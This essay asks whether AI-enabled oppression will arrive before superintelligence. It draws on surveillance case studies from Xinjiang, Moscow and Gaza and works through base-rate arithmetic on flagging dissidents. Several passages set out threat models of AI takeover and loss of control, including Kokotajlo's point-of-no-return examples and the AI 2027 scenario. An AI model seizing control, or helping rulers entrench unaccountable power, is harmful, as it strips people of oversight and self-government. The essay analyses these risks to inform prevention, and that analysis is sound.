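# Will an AI-enabled oppressive order come before superintelligence?

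## The two outcomes and what it means for one to come first

People who study the long-term dangers of artificial intelligence worry about two outcomes in particular. In the first, a ruler or small group uses AI to watch, police and manipulate a population until the population can no longer remove them. In the second, someone builds a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field, and either humans lose control of it or the few who keep control gain more power than anyone can resist. Some writers expect the oppression to come first because they think surveillance and repression need less capable AI. Others expect the two to arrive together, or superintelligence to come first.

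Which outcome comes first affects what to prepare for. If oppression comes first, society needs to act soon to limit surveillance and to keep elections that can unseat a government. If superintelligence comes first, more depends on alignment, the technical work of making AI systems pursue the aims their builders intend, and on who gets to instruct such a system. The sequence also affects how much time there is to prepare. *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that a career plan that takes many years to produce results is a bad one if they arrive too late to help. Ten years of training in alignment research would not prepare a student for a country whose rulers had taken over the laboratories by then.

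### What counts as an oppressive order

An oppressive order is a political system in which a ruler or small group controls the population by force, surveillance or manipulation, and the population cannot lawfully remove them. A government that reads everyone's messages and leaves office when it loses an election is bad, but it isn't an oppressive order. A one-party state may well be one, even if it keeps most of its subjects comfortable. Some dystopias fall outside the definition because they have no rulers. For example, rules that every member of a society hates can persist because each member punishes anyone who breaks them.

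The order is AI-enabled only if AI does a substantial part of the controlling. Oppression long predates AI. The Kim family has ruled North Korea for three generations through informers, prison camps and closed borders, and its rule would probably survive the loss of whatever AI it has.

Oppressive orders differ in severity (from jailed journalists to enslavement and mass murder), in scope and in duration. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) similarly sorts dangers of every kind by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity. A risk is "endurable" if the victims can recover or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it kills them or irreversibly cripples the lives they could have led. Genocide is local and terminal on this grid, and so is the permanent enslavement of a people. The existential risks are those that are both global and terminal, which would "annihilate Earth-originating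 intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

When oppression is global, its duration alone can determine whether it counts as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom classed a "Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade" as endurable because humanity could eventually recover, though he granted that it could be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted groups. He took the same view of a worldwide dark age, provided it ended. An equally cruel regime that never ended would be an existential catastrophe. Such permanence is usually called lock-in, a situation in which nobody, inside or outside, can any longer change the rulers, institutions or values.

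The answer differs across three scopes of oppression, so each needs separate treatment. National oppression covers one country, as in North Korea. Leading-power oppression covers a state at the frontier of AI development, which today means the United States or China. It already exists in China, where the Communist Party has governed since 1949 and voters cannot remove it. Global oppression, which is hypothetical, would cover all or nearly all of humanity. Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, lists "unrecoverable dystopia" beside extinction and the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as ways humanity could lose its future. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he described "a world in chains", where a totalitarian regime has risen to global power and forced people into extremely constrained lives. Ord conceded that this may still sound technologically impossible, but thought it would take little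 change from trends already visible.

The middle scope, oppression in a leading power, matters because that country's rulers can speed up work on superintelligence, stop it at home, or seize the result. A small dictatorship that imports its cameras has little effect on when anyone builds superintelligence. The open question also differs between leading powers. In China, the oppressive order came decades before modern AI, so the question is whether AI will make it impossible to remove. In the United States, the question is whether such an order will arise at all.

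### AGI, superintelligence and the gap between them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence goes far beyond that. The difference matters here because a ruler may not need AI that is better than any human. A secret police force needs people to read letters, follow suspects and compile files, and AGI could do this work without the risk that staff refuse. If AGI, or something well short of it, is enough for lasting control, then would-be rulers get their tools before superintelligence arrives. The interval is the years between the arrival of those tools and superintelligence, and oppression comes first only if someone builds an oppressive order within it.

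Some forecasters would leave little time between AGI and superintelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario with specific dates, which Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with him, summarised as AGI by 2027 and AI takeover by 2030. AI takeover means AI systems gaining control over humanity against human wishes, which is different from superintelligence, so three years is at best a rough guide to the gap. Three years may still be enough for oppression to take hold in a single country. Hitler went from chancellor to sole ruler of Germany in about a year and a half, without AI. But nobody has ever conquered the whole world, and an interval long enough for national oppression could be far too short for global oppression.

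Superintelligence might also never arrive. James O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* disputes that it is inevitable and treats that idea as a narrative that technology leaders promote. If superintelligence never arrives, any AI-enabled oppressive order would come first by default. Two people can therefore expect oppression to come first for different reasons. One may think AI-enabled tyranny is close, while the other only thinks superintelligence is far off.

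### From the weakest version to the strongest

Whether oppression comes first depends on how much oppression the claim requires. The weakest version requires only that some government uses AI to help control people who cannot vote it out. This version is already true, because Chinese police have used face recognition and data-matching software against the Uyghurs of Xinjiang, and no superintelligence exists. The strongest version requires a permanent order over all of humanity, which has never existed, with or without AI.

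| Version | What has to happen before superintelligence | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted oppression | A government uses AI to help control people who cannot lawfully remove it | It has happened in some countries |
| Lasting national oppression | AI makes one such government practically impossible to remove | Too early to tell; only decades of survival would show it |
| Leading-power oppression | An oppressive order in the United States or China comes to rest on AI | China has the order, which is older than its AI; Americans can still vote their government out |
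| Permanent global oppression | One order controls nearly all of humanity and nobody can ever end it | No precedent |

Much of the disagreement comes from people considering different versions of the claim. Someone who points to Xinjiang and someone who points out that no world government is in sight can both be right. The weakest version is the least informative, because the governments concerned were oppressive before they bought the software, and because its truth is little evidence of whether the stronger versions will follow.

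In the strongest version, the oppressive order is global and permanent, but nobody can observe permanence. A regime that controls the world in 2035 and falls in 2045, when a superintelligence changes the balance of power, was never permanent. So a permanent global order that comes first must either survive the arrival of superintelligence or prevent it. Bostrom described a case of prevention in 2002, in which a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world, uses advanced surveillance or mind control to secure its government against insurrection, and permanently holds back technology.

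He also described the reverse order, in which a small group controls the first superintelligence, selects its goals, and uses it to form a repressive world government. Bostrom classed the blocked-progress case as a "crunch", in which human life continues but its development stops permanently, and judged crunches much less probable than sudden extinction. He classed the superintelligence case as a "shriek", in which humanity develops further but realises only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable, and he gave shrieks substantial probability. These were one philosopher's judgements, made long before today's AI, and he did not compare the two scenarios directly.

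### The point of no return

Even with the version settled, "first" can refer to when an outcome happens or to when it becomes too late to do much to prevent it. Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that the date of AI takeover that matters for planning is the day when people who want to reduce the risk can no longer do so significantly. He called this the point of no return and thought it might come years before any AI held political power.

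Kokotajlo gave three examples of how people could lose the ability to prevent an AI catastrophe before it happens. In one, developers have a superhuman AI that they have not yet released. Nobody knows how to align it, rival developers will soon have their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. The AI's conquest may take years, but it is already too late to stop. In another, companies use many weak and narrow AIs across the economy. Capabilities improve much faster than safety techniques, and the money at stake creates too much political opposition to any slowdown. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate too tribal for anyone to get a hearing about AI risk. Kokotajlo quotes Ord making the same point about existential risk in general: people should focus on the time when they can still act, which may come well before the event itself.

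Kokotajlo was writing about AI takeover, but the reasoning also applies to oppression. Each outcome has two dates, when it becomes unavoidable and when it happens, and which outcome comes first can depend on which dates we compare. Suppose that in 2030 a faction secretly secures the obedience of every automated weapon in a country, but elections continue to change the government until the faction cancels them in 2036. Suppose also that the race to superintelligence becomes unstoppable in 2032 and that a laboratory finishes the system in 2034. Superintelligence then arrives two years before the oppressive order, even though oppression passed its point of no return two years earlier than superintelligence did. The dates are invented, but the situation is plausible, and someone deciding in 2029 where to put her effort would need to know which point of no return comes first. That is harder to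 establish than which outcome happens first, because everyone would notice the cancelled election, while perhaps nobody outside the faction would know it controlled the weapons.

A point of no return also depends on who is trying to prevent the outcome, and with what means. Kokotajlo's definition refers to "we AI risk reducers", a specific group with limited influence. Dissidents inside a country may lose any chance of removing their rulers decades before a foreign alliance does, so a claim that some date is "too late" needs to specify for whom. Kokotajlo also allowed that influence might decline over several years, and that the decline might already have begun. If the loss is gradual, a single date is a simplification.

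The start of an oppressive order may be especially hard to date, whereas the launch of a superintelligence might be dated from a laboratory's records. An AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately seizes state power and relies on AI in place of human supporters, would happen on a particular day. But autocratisation, a measurable decline in a country's democratic institutions that is often led by an elected government, takes years. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, thinks extreme concentration of power could come about without a coup or a dramatic end to democracy. In her interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she doubts that checks and balances which evolved over centuries, at human speed, will carry over to large AI workforces. Elections might continue but stop mattering, and historians could dispute indefinitely when people lost their lawful means of removing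 their rulers.

### Where the idea comes from

The fear of permanent tyranny is older than the claim about which outcome comes first. In 2002 Bostrom described a world government that depended on surveillance, and the economist Bryan Caplan later asked what would let a totalitarian regime last. Neither made much of AI. Bostrom later told Florence Read that existential risks include a global surveillance dystopia "that you could never overthrow". Ord's 2020 book treats unrecoverable dystopia as one of the main classes of existential catastrophe.

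In an essay on narrow, non-agentic AI, Richard Ngo set aside the danger of AI systems with general capabilities acting on their own and asked what dangers remained. The first question on his closing list was what makes global totalitarianism more likely. He reasoned that as rulers delegate more of the work of control to AI, the ruling group can shrink, even to a single dictator.

The versions current in 2026 also compare what the two dangers require. Reistad argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that stable totalitarianism needs strictly weaker AI than extinction through misaligned AI does. A related forum essay, *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, argues that those who control AI will accumulate economic power faster than political institutions can correct it.

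## Whether oppressive control needs less capable AI than superintelligence

Reistad's claim that totalitarianism needs weaker AI than extinction does is about capability, and getting from there to a claim about timing takes several more steps. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that gives the core argument of his post *The Front-Running Catastrophe*, Reistad names three technologies that stable totalitarianism requires: "omni-surveillance", autonomous lethal systems and AI-assisted internal security. He adds that concentrating power doesn't even need AGI. Written out in full, the argument for oppression first looks like this:

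1. An oppressive order becomes stable once its rulers can watch everyone, have weapons that fire without human operators, and have AI that helps the security services find and stop opponents.
2. All of this needs strictly weaker AI than a misaligned AI would have to be to cause human extinction.
3. A superintelligence is at least as capable as an AI that could cause extinction.
4. Developers build weaker AI before stronger AI, so the tools of control arrive before superintelligence.
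5. Some ruler or faction uses the tools to complete an oppressive order before anyone builds a superintelligence.

Reistad states the second premise outright. The first goes beyond his wording, because he calls the three technologies necessary for stable totalitarianism, and the argument works only if they are sufficient. A dictator could have all three and still lose power to his own generals. The third premise is easy to accept, because if an AI well short of superintelligence could wipe out humanity, say with an engineered virus, then tools weaker than that AI are also weaker than superintelligence. Most of the dispute is about whether weapons can work with AI no more capable than cameras need, and whether anyone would finish building the order before superintelligence arrives.

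### Surveillance with the AI of 2026

There is a fairly good case that present AI is enough for surveillance. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting communications data on a vast scale. The journalist James Ball recalls in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026) that the agency then struggled to show Congress any benefit from the billions of dollars it had spent. The success it could point to was catching a donation of $8,500 to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabab. The NSA could collect far more than it could analyse. Similarly, nobody watched most of what London's street cameras recorded.

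Language models remove much of that limit because they can read messages, match records and summarise what they find. Ball, who reported on the Snowden files for the *Guardian*, concludes that all-pervasive surveillance is now "a matter of policy and budget priorities alone". Governments hold plenty of unread material. McKenzie, in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, gives the example of FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit. It receives about four million reports of suspicious activity a year and reads almost none of them, but a language model could read them all.

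Ball illustrates his claim with an imagined crackdown on protests against immigration raids in an American city. Federal agencies use legally bought data to match anonymous social media accounts to real people. The FBI runs hundreds of AI personas that post for months, earn people's trust and get into the protesters' private chat groups. Face recognition then alerts the police whenever someone on their list crosses a police line. Ball argues that existing models could handle all of this.

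He draws on conversations with police, former intelligence agents and people inside AI companies. These are useful evidence of what insiders believe, but he doesn't show such a system working from end to end. His scenario also needs many willing people. Officers make the arrests, prosecutors bring the charges, and the administration has to persuade the courts that existing law allows it. Crushing a protest also falls far short of making a government impossible to remove.

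The security writer Bruce Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney put the date slightly later. In a July 2026 *Guardian* article, summarised in Guillaud's *La surveillance ou le progrès social* (2026), they expect AI to be able to follow everything people do in public, and much of what they do in private, in the near future. They think the most lasting harm will be the chilling effect, in which people who know they may be watched avoid anything that could look deviant. If so, surveillance can control people before it works very well, since someone who stays home from a demonstration because of a camera doesn't know whether anyone analyses the footage.

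### Six systems in six countries

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, studied six AI systems that governments and companies have already deployed. They followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea through procurement, testing and oversight to its current state. They used public sources such as procurement notices, technical audits, leaked screenshots and journalists' investigations. They asked which features of each system served authoritarian practices, such as weakening accountability or punishing people pre-emptively.

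The systems serve very different governments and purposes. Flock Safety's cameras read number plates in the United States, and British police use live face recognition from vans. Amsterdam built SlimmeCheck to detect welfare fraud. The Israeli military used Lavender to pick out suspected militants in Gaza. In Xinjiang, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) combines police, medical, location and other data on the Uyghur population. Sfera lets passengers pay for the Moscow metro with their faces.

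Sania and colleagues conclude that AI can enable authoritarianism without "highly capable models". They had expected the enabling features to vary significantly between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear split. Agencies merged databases that had nothing to do with policing, the law exempted security services, and staff ignored safeguards that depended on their cooperation.

Xinjiang is the clearest case of oppressive control using AI less capable than superintelligence. Advanced computer vision feeds data into IJOP, but investigations found that simple rules, not machine-learning predictions, determined whom the police detained. By 2022, Moscow police had used Sfera to detain 141 residents over protests, and many former protesters reported arrests shortly before major holidays. In Gaza, according to investigative reports, analysts spent 20 seconds on each person Lavender flagged,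 checking only that the target was male, although the system had a 10% error margin.

This is good evidence that crude AI can make repression easier, but much weaker evidence about how capable AI must be to keep a regime in power. Sania and colleagues treated authoritarianism as a set of practices that can occur in a democracy. They looked for features that help abuse and left the features that restrain it to later research. Wherever coercion followed, people carried it out. In Xinjiang, IJOP's lists led to detentions only because police acted on them.

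### The case for both arriving together

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that this need for obedient people limits today's autocracies, because humans often refuse to be inhumane beyond a certain point. He thinks AI would remove that limit. But the AI he has in mind is above AGI and close to superintelligence. His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

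Amodei lists four ways such AI could entrench an autocracy:

- It could run millions or billions of armed drones, enough to defeat any military and to follow every citizen around.
- It could break into almost any computer system, make sense of all the world's electronic communications, and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so.
- It could get to know individuals over years and talk many or most of them into whatever ideology the ruler wants.
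- It could advise the ruler on strategy, including on how best to use the other three.

He also thinks that a population without its own powerful AI would find it very hard to overthrow such a government, because any effective countermeasure would need comparably capable AI.

If lasting oppression does need tools like these, they arrive at about the same time as superintelligence, leaving almost no interval. Amodei has another reason to expect a short interval. AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code in January, and he thought one generation of AI might be only one or two years from building the next by itself. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he strongly believed powerful AI would arrive within a year or two. The essay is more cautious, giving a "decent chance" in that time and a very strong chance in the next few years.

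Amodei describes what very capable AI could do for a dictator, but he doesn't show that a dictator needs it. The Kims have ruled North Korea without it. Amodei also suggests that AI surveillance and propaganda might be enough to take over a country without any drones. His essay supports the narrower claim that repression could become much harsher and harder to resist once rulers have powerful AI. It leaves open whether less complete control could last.

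Amodei's later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which appeared by June 2026, treats some of the tools as much nearer than others. He writes that a fully automated drone army "sounds like science fiction today". Surveillance requires a smaller advance, because American agencies can already buy data that people share with private companies and analyse it in bulk. Amodei wants the law to stop this practice. He is close to Ball about surveillance, and he disagrees with Reistad mostly about weapons.

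The weapons matter because AI improves at different tasks at different rates. In the January essay, Amodei reported that models were starting to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems and that the drones in Ukraine were not yet fully autonomous. An AI could become good enough at research to help build a superintelligence before any machine can hold a city block without human troops. Controlling a crowd takes hardware that works in rain and on staircases, and factories to make it in quantity. If research ability comes first, the fourth premise fails for weapons even if it holds for surveillance.

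How capable AI must be for oppressive control also depends on the scope of that control. A ruler who already commands a police force can use AI to support its officers rather than replace them. Anyone who wants to control all of humanity has to overcome other countries' armies, some of which have nuclear weapons. Amodei worries that powerful AI could do this, for example by finding ways to detect and strike nuclear submarines, but weaker AI seems unable to do so. Forethought likewise says that the coups it warns about would need far more advanced AI than today's. Reistad's second premise is therefore more plausible for national oppression than for global oppression.

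### From available tools to a working system

Even if every tool of control needed only AI less capable than superintelligence, oppression would not have to come first. In the 1960s, East Germany ran a police state using telephone taps, filing cabinets and a national network of police stations. Britain had much the same equipment and did not become a police state. A country can have the means of oppression for decades while nobody in power uses them that way, or while those who try get stopped.

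For the argument to hold, a government must start early enough to finish installing its systems of control before superintelligence arrives. If AI good enough for lasting control arrives in 2027 and superintelligence in 2032, a government that starts at once and takes three years finishes in 2030, but one that takes eight years finishes in 2035, which is too late. A lower technical requirement lengthens the interval between the two arrivals but does not reduce the time a government needs to put the tools to work.

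How long new technology takes to spread is a central subject of *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish the invention of a method, such as the large language model, from the products built with it and from the slow process in which organisations adopt those products and change how they work. Electricity made little difference to productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines to benefit from it. The essay cites a study that found 40% of American adults using generative AI in August 2024, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The figures are two years old, but people can still have access to a tool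 without relying on it.

Slow adoption seems to delay oppression far more than it delays superintelligence. A company could build a superintelligence inside its own data centres without the rest of society changing. AI-enabled control of a country requires connecting many agencies' databases, equipping police stations and getting officers to act on the results. If AI methods improve quickly while adoption takes decades, superintelligence comes first even though it is harder to invent.

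Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept that conclusion. They think progress in methods has speed limits too, and that superintelligence, as usually conceived, is incoherent. A reader who accepts their whole view should expect any AI-enabled oppression to come first by default. To conclude that superintelligence comes first, a reader has to accept their account of slow adoption but reject their doubts about what AI can become.

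Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption also fits secret police less well than it fits hospitals. They had earlier compiled about 50 applications in which institutions use machine learning to predict people's behavior or outcomes, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. A major reason is safety, since complex models can fail in ways that developers don't catch in testing. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Hospitals have strong reasons to avoid such errors. The police in Xinjiang didn't wait for an accurate model, and a police force that wants to frighten a minority may not mind detaining the wrong people.

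If agencies already make consequential decisions about people with simple regression models, a government can automate a good deal of repression without waiting for newer methods to spread. Rulers can also avoid some legal restrictions and public objections. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts intelligence and law enforcement work from its restrictions. Moscow introduced Sfera as a convenient way to pay fares, so the cameras were in place before many passengers had reason to object. Once a country has the cameras and databases, it can improve its analysis partly by installing new software.

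Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so it gives little guidance on how long armed robots would take to spread. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that AI is therefore a continuation of earlier technologies. If adoption later speeds up, its early pace is a poor guide to how long a government would need to establish oppressive control with AI.

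Public opposition can add to the delay. In early 2026, Amazon's doorbell camera company Ring ran a Super Bowl advertisement about using its customers' cameras to find a lost dog. Viewers saw that the same network could find people. Salon's *Big Tech still dreams of mass surveillance* (2026) reports that the backlash led Ring to cancel a deal with Flock Safety. Amsterdam dismantled SlimmeCheck after audits for bias; during testing, the system had been more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants.

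Suppliers can refuse too. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, the Trump administration barred Anthropic from government contracts in February 2026 because the company would not let the government use its product for domestic surveillance or certain autonomous weapons. A refusal like this slows a government only if no rival will sell it a comparable model.

These obstacles have had mixed effects. Sania and colleagues found that officials had formally dismantled only one of the six systems, SlimmeCheck. Lavender may no longer be in use, and the other four were still expanding. Sania and colleagues also report that Flock's cameras operate in more than 6,000 US cities. Businesses, homeowners' associations and police forces each run their own cameras, so no single decision can shut the network down.

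Opposition also depends on customers, auditors or companies that are free to refuse. Where they aren't, as in Xinjiang, a government can go from buying the tools to using them much faster, but such a government is already oppressive. In the United States, the same tools could be available for years before any government both wanted to use them against its opponents and managed to. The argument that oppression will come first therefore requires a reason to expect this to happen before superintelligence, and the lower technical requirements for oppression don't provide one.

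### What each part of control requires

Much of the disagreement comes from treating control as a single capability. Existing AI can largely handle collecting and analysing data and finding suspects for the police to arrest. Soldiers are harder to replace, and their refusal to shoot most directly affects whether a government survives. A ruler who needs workers' labour and taxes also has something to lose if they strike.

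Persuasion is the part of oppressive control for which the required level of AI capability is hardest to judge. Amodei expects that much stronger models could brainwash many people. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They objected that participants in many tests of AI persuasion have little or nothing at stake, whereas people can lose a great deal by accepting a dictatorship. But a regime may not need to convert its subjects at all, since fear and isolation might be enough.

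| Part of control | AI it needs | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Little beyond face and number-plate recognition, added to cameras, phones and commercial records | Exists and is in wide use |
| Analysing data | Language models that read text, match records and answer questions about individuals | Exists, though predicting who will dissent is error-prone |
| Persuading | Chatbots that win the trust of individuals; perhaps far stronger AI to make a whole population loyal | Convincing chatbots exist; nobody has shown that AI can secure a population's loyalty |
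| Policing | Recognition and tracking to find suspects; capable robots to arrest them without officers | AI can help find suspects; human officers still make the arrests |
| Replacing soldiers | Weapons that choose targets, coordinate and fire without human operators, reliably enough to hold down a population | Armed drones exist; an automated army that could do this does not |
| Replacing workers | AGI for office work, and capable robots for physical work | AI writes most of the code at major AI companies; the economy as a whole still depends on people |

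## How AI surveillance finds dissent, and where it errs

There is more evidence about finding suspects than about any other part of oppressive control. A government that uses AI against dissent collects data, links it to named people, scores them by how likely they seem to cause trouble, and acts on the scores. People notice and change their behaviour, which makes the data collected next less reliable.

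### From data to detention

China's pandemic controls show how much a government can expand data collection in a short time. According to an interview in The Markup, Chinese police used to reserve real-time tracking for defined categories of "persons of interest" and were very unlikely to track an ordinary citizen from day to day. During the pandemic, everyone got a health code, a barcode on their phone based on where they had been in the previous two weeks. State telecom companies typically tracked people's movements and shared the data with health authorities.

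Police can use such data against someone only once they know whose it is. Face recognition identifies people in camera footage by matching their faces to photographs on file. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) cites an August 2018 contract in which a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a face-recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

The best-known case of scoring is Xinjiang. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, describe a system there that combines biometric data, phone tracking and "AI-driven risk scoring" of the Uyghur population. That description may overstate AI's role, since Sania and colleagues describe simple rules behind the detentions. On either account, the authorities put a whole ethnic group under suspicion, regardless of what individual members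 had done.

A score harms nobody until someone acts on it. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) lists four features that AI surveillance and censorship systems share: mass data intake, opaque inference, automated decisions and "no human in the loop". The last feature fits software that deletes social media posts but fits Xinjiang poorly, because officers there made the arrests. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (*Journal of Democracy*, October 2026), the political scientist Jason Lian argues more generally that "seeing is not enforcing" and that a regime's henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey.

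Health codes came closer to automatic enforcement. In June 2022, hundreds of customers of regional banks in Henan province travelled to its capital, Zhengzhou, to demand access to their frozen deposits. According to the newsletter ChinAI, their codes turned red when they tried to enter railway stations and hotels. A red code marked its holder as an infection risk, so the officials who changed the codes could stop a protest without sending police to arrest anyone. The city removed one senior official from office and disciplined four others for overreaching.

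People who know about surveillance also try to avoid it by wearing masks, using coded language, and moving from public posts to private chats. Carrozza and colleagues add that censors who delete a post after it has spread can alert people that something important has happened. They also think heavy surveillance may lower trust in the government, and research has found more protest where trust is lower.

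### The cost of reading

Language models greatly cut the cost of reading what governments collect, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 100 million people each send 20 messages a day. An officer who reads one message every 10 seconds for eight hours gets through 2,880, so reading everything would take almost 700,000 officers. At 50 tokens (words or parts of words) a message, one day's messages come to 100 billion tokens. A small language model that costs 10 cents per million tokens could read them all for $10,000. These inputs are assumptions, but even at a hundred times that price, the model would cost far less than the officers' wages.

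Language models also make euphemisms less effective for evading surveillance. Older software that searches for banned words misses a euphemism until a censor adds it to the list, whereas a language model can often work out the meaning from context. But the model can still misread recorded conversations, and it has no access to unrecorded ones.

There is still little public evidence of governments using language models this way. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) recounts a case in which OpenAI banned a group of accounts it called "Peer Review". The users had asked ChatGPT to debug code for a social media monitoring tool and to analyse screenshots of announcements for Uyghur rights protests. They had also drafted promotional material that described sending the tool's output to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests abroad. The case is good evidence that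 someone was trying to build and sell such a tool, but it doesn't establish that the tool worked, since promotional material is weak evidence of that.

### Why most of the people flagged may be innocent

A system that looks for dissidents can err by flagging harmless people (false positives) or by missing real opponents (false negatives). When opponents are rare, even a low false-positive rate can mean that nearly everyone flagged is harmless.

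If 10,000 people in a country of 100 million are organising against the government, a system that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 9,000 organisers and 999,900 other people. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 1,009,000 people flagged will be organisers, and the system will miss the other 1,000 organisers.

In general, if *b* is the share of organisers in the population, *s* the share of organisers whom the system finds, and *f* the share of everyone else whom it wrongly flags, then

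share of flagged people who are organisers = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Here *b* is 1 in 10,000, so *f* has to be about that low for about half of the flagged people to be organisers. If *f* falls from 1% to 1 in 10,000 and the system still finds 90% of the organisers, it makes 9,999 wrong flags and 9,000 correct ones, so 47% of the flagged people are organisers.

The government can reduce wrong flags by requiring stronger evidence before the system flags anyone, but the system then misses more organisers. A better system could reduce wrong flags without missing more organisers. The middle row of the table assumes that the original system would find only half of the organisers at a stricter setting.

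| System | Organisers flagged | Organisers missed | Others flagged | Organisers as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 9,000 | 1,000 | 999,900 | 0.9% |
| Original system, stricter setting | 5,000 | 5,000 | 9,999 | 33% |
| Better system | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9,999 | 47% |

A government could also check its list before acting on it. At one hour per file, checking a million files would take about 500 officers a year of work, which a large police force could manage even without AI. If the check were as accurate as the original system and made independent errors, it would leave 8,100 organisers and about 10,000 others on the list. But assuming independence is optimistic, because an officer who reads the same misleading messages as the software may well make the same mistake, and one who fears blame for clearing a real dissident has a reason not to clear anyone.

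### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that neither more data nor better engineering will let autocrats escape this trade-off, which they call "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". Any system that estimates probabilities needs a threshold above which it labels a person, message or behaviour risky. If the regime lowers the threshold, it catches more opponents who would otherwise be free to organise, but it also punishes more innocent people, who may turn against it.

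They expect regimes to swing between the two errors, which they call "threshold whiplash". Beijing judges local officials partly by whether they prevent protests and petitions, so the officials enforce too much and manipulate the figures they report. When the public reacts, Beijing steps in to loosen the controls and repair the damage with propaganda, then tightens the controls again around the next politically sensitive moment.

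Anastasopoulos and Lian also point to China's register of algorithms. Since March 2022, large platforms whose recommendation systems could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file details of those systems with the Cyberspace Administration of China and update them when the systems change. Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as evidence of a continuing struggle over how much error to tolerate. The register shows that Beijing cares about the systems' settings as well as their results. But recommendation systems determine which videos people see, so the register is only indirect evidence about how police decide whom to suspect.

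The end of zero-covid, China's policy of suppressing every outbreak, is their main example of whiplash. Local officials enforced lockdowns rigidly for nearly three years. In November 2022, protests broke out across the country. Demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, which expressed dissent without forbidden words. On December 7, amid mounting economic and administrative strain, Beijing announced its most sweeping easing of restrictions. The University of Georgia's *The "Calibration Dilemma"*, a summary of the research, puts more of the blame on AI. In its account, AI-enabled monitoring caused widespread unrest by flagging enormous numbers of people as potential risks.

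The episode shows that broad controls can provoke the unrest they were meant to prevent, or at least fail to contain it. It's a weaker example of a badly set threshold, because health codes estimated exposure to a virus, not disloyalty, and people who really had been exposed resented confinement too. A more accurate code would have left the lockdowns in place. Echowall's *Old regime new tech* explains the episode without AI, arguing that local officials who feared for their careers competed to invent the strictest measures. Anastasopoulos and Lian include such incentives in their account, which makes it hard to tell how much the prediction errors added.

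The protesters' treatment also fits the whiplash story poorly, because Beijing loosened its health controls without becoming more tolerant of dissent. Mind Matters' *Life After Zero-Covid* (2023), which draws partly on NPR's reporting, describes a group of young women who attended a vigil in Beijing for the victims of an apartment fire in Urumqi. Police summoned them a few days later and released them. Between December 18 and 24, after the easing, police detained them again, took them to an undisclosed location and made them sign blank arrest warrants.

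### Would better AI solve the problem?

Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that any imperfect system has to trade one error against the other, but the errors need not stay large enough to matter. If a system found 90% of the organisers and wrongly flagged one person in a million, the country in the example would have 9,000 correct flags and about 100 wrong ones. Rulers would still have to set a threshold, but few would worry about where to set it.

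How close AI can get to that depends on the task. Finding out who attended a demonstration yesterday mostly means matching faces and phone locations, and better software and more cameras should keep reducing the errors. Predicting who will organise a demonstration next year is much harder, because the person may not have decided yet and there are few past organisers to learn from. Police also rarely learn that someone they detained was harmless, so a system trained on their records may repeat their mistakes. The blank-paper protests were decentralised, and a perfect list of known organisers would have missed anyone who joined spontaneously.

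A regime may not need that much accuracy, though. Deterrence depends on how much a person's conduct changes their chance of punishment. In the original example, someone who organises has a 90% chance of being on the list, compared with 1% for someone who stays quiet. Staying quiet is clearly safer, even though over 99% of the people on the list are innocent. If the system flagged half of all quiet citizens, people would have less reason to obey.

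The chilling effect that Schneier and Penney describe doesn't depend on accuracy either. Anastasopoulos and Lian call it a "panopticon bluff" when a regime encourages people to believe that its surveillance sees everything. They hope that activists can weaken the fear by teaching people how often the systems fail. This should work best where the systems do fail often. If the police can identify most people at a demonstration, telling protesters that surveillance is a bluff could get them arrested.

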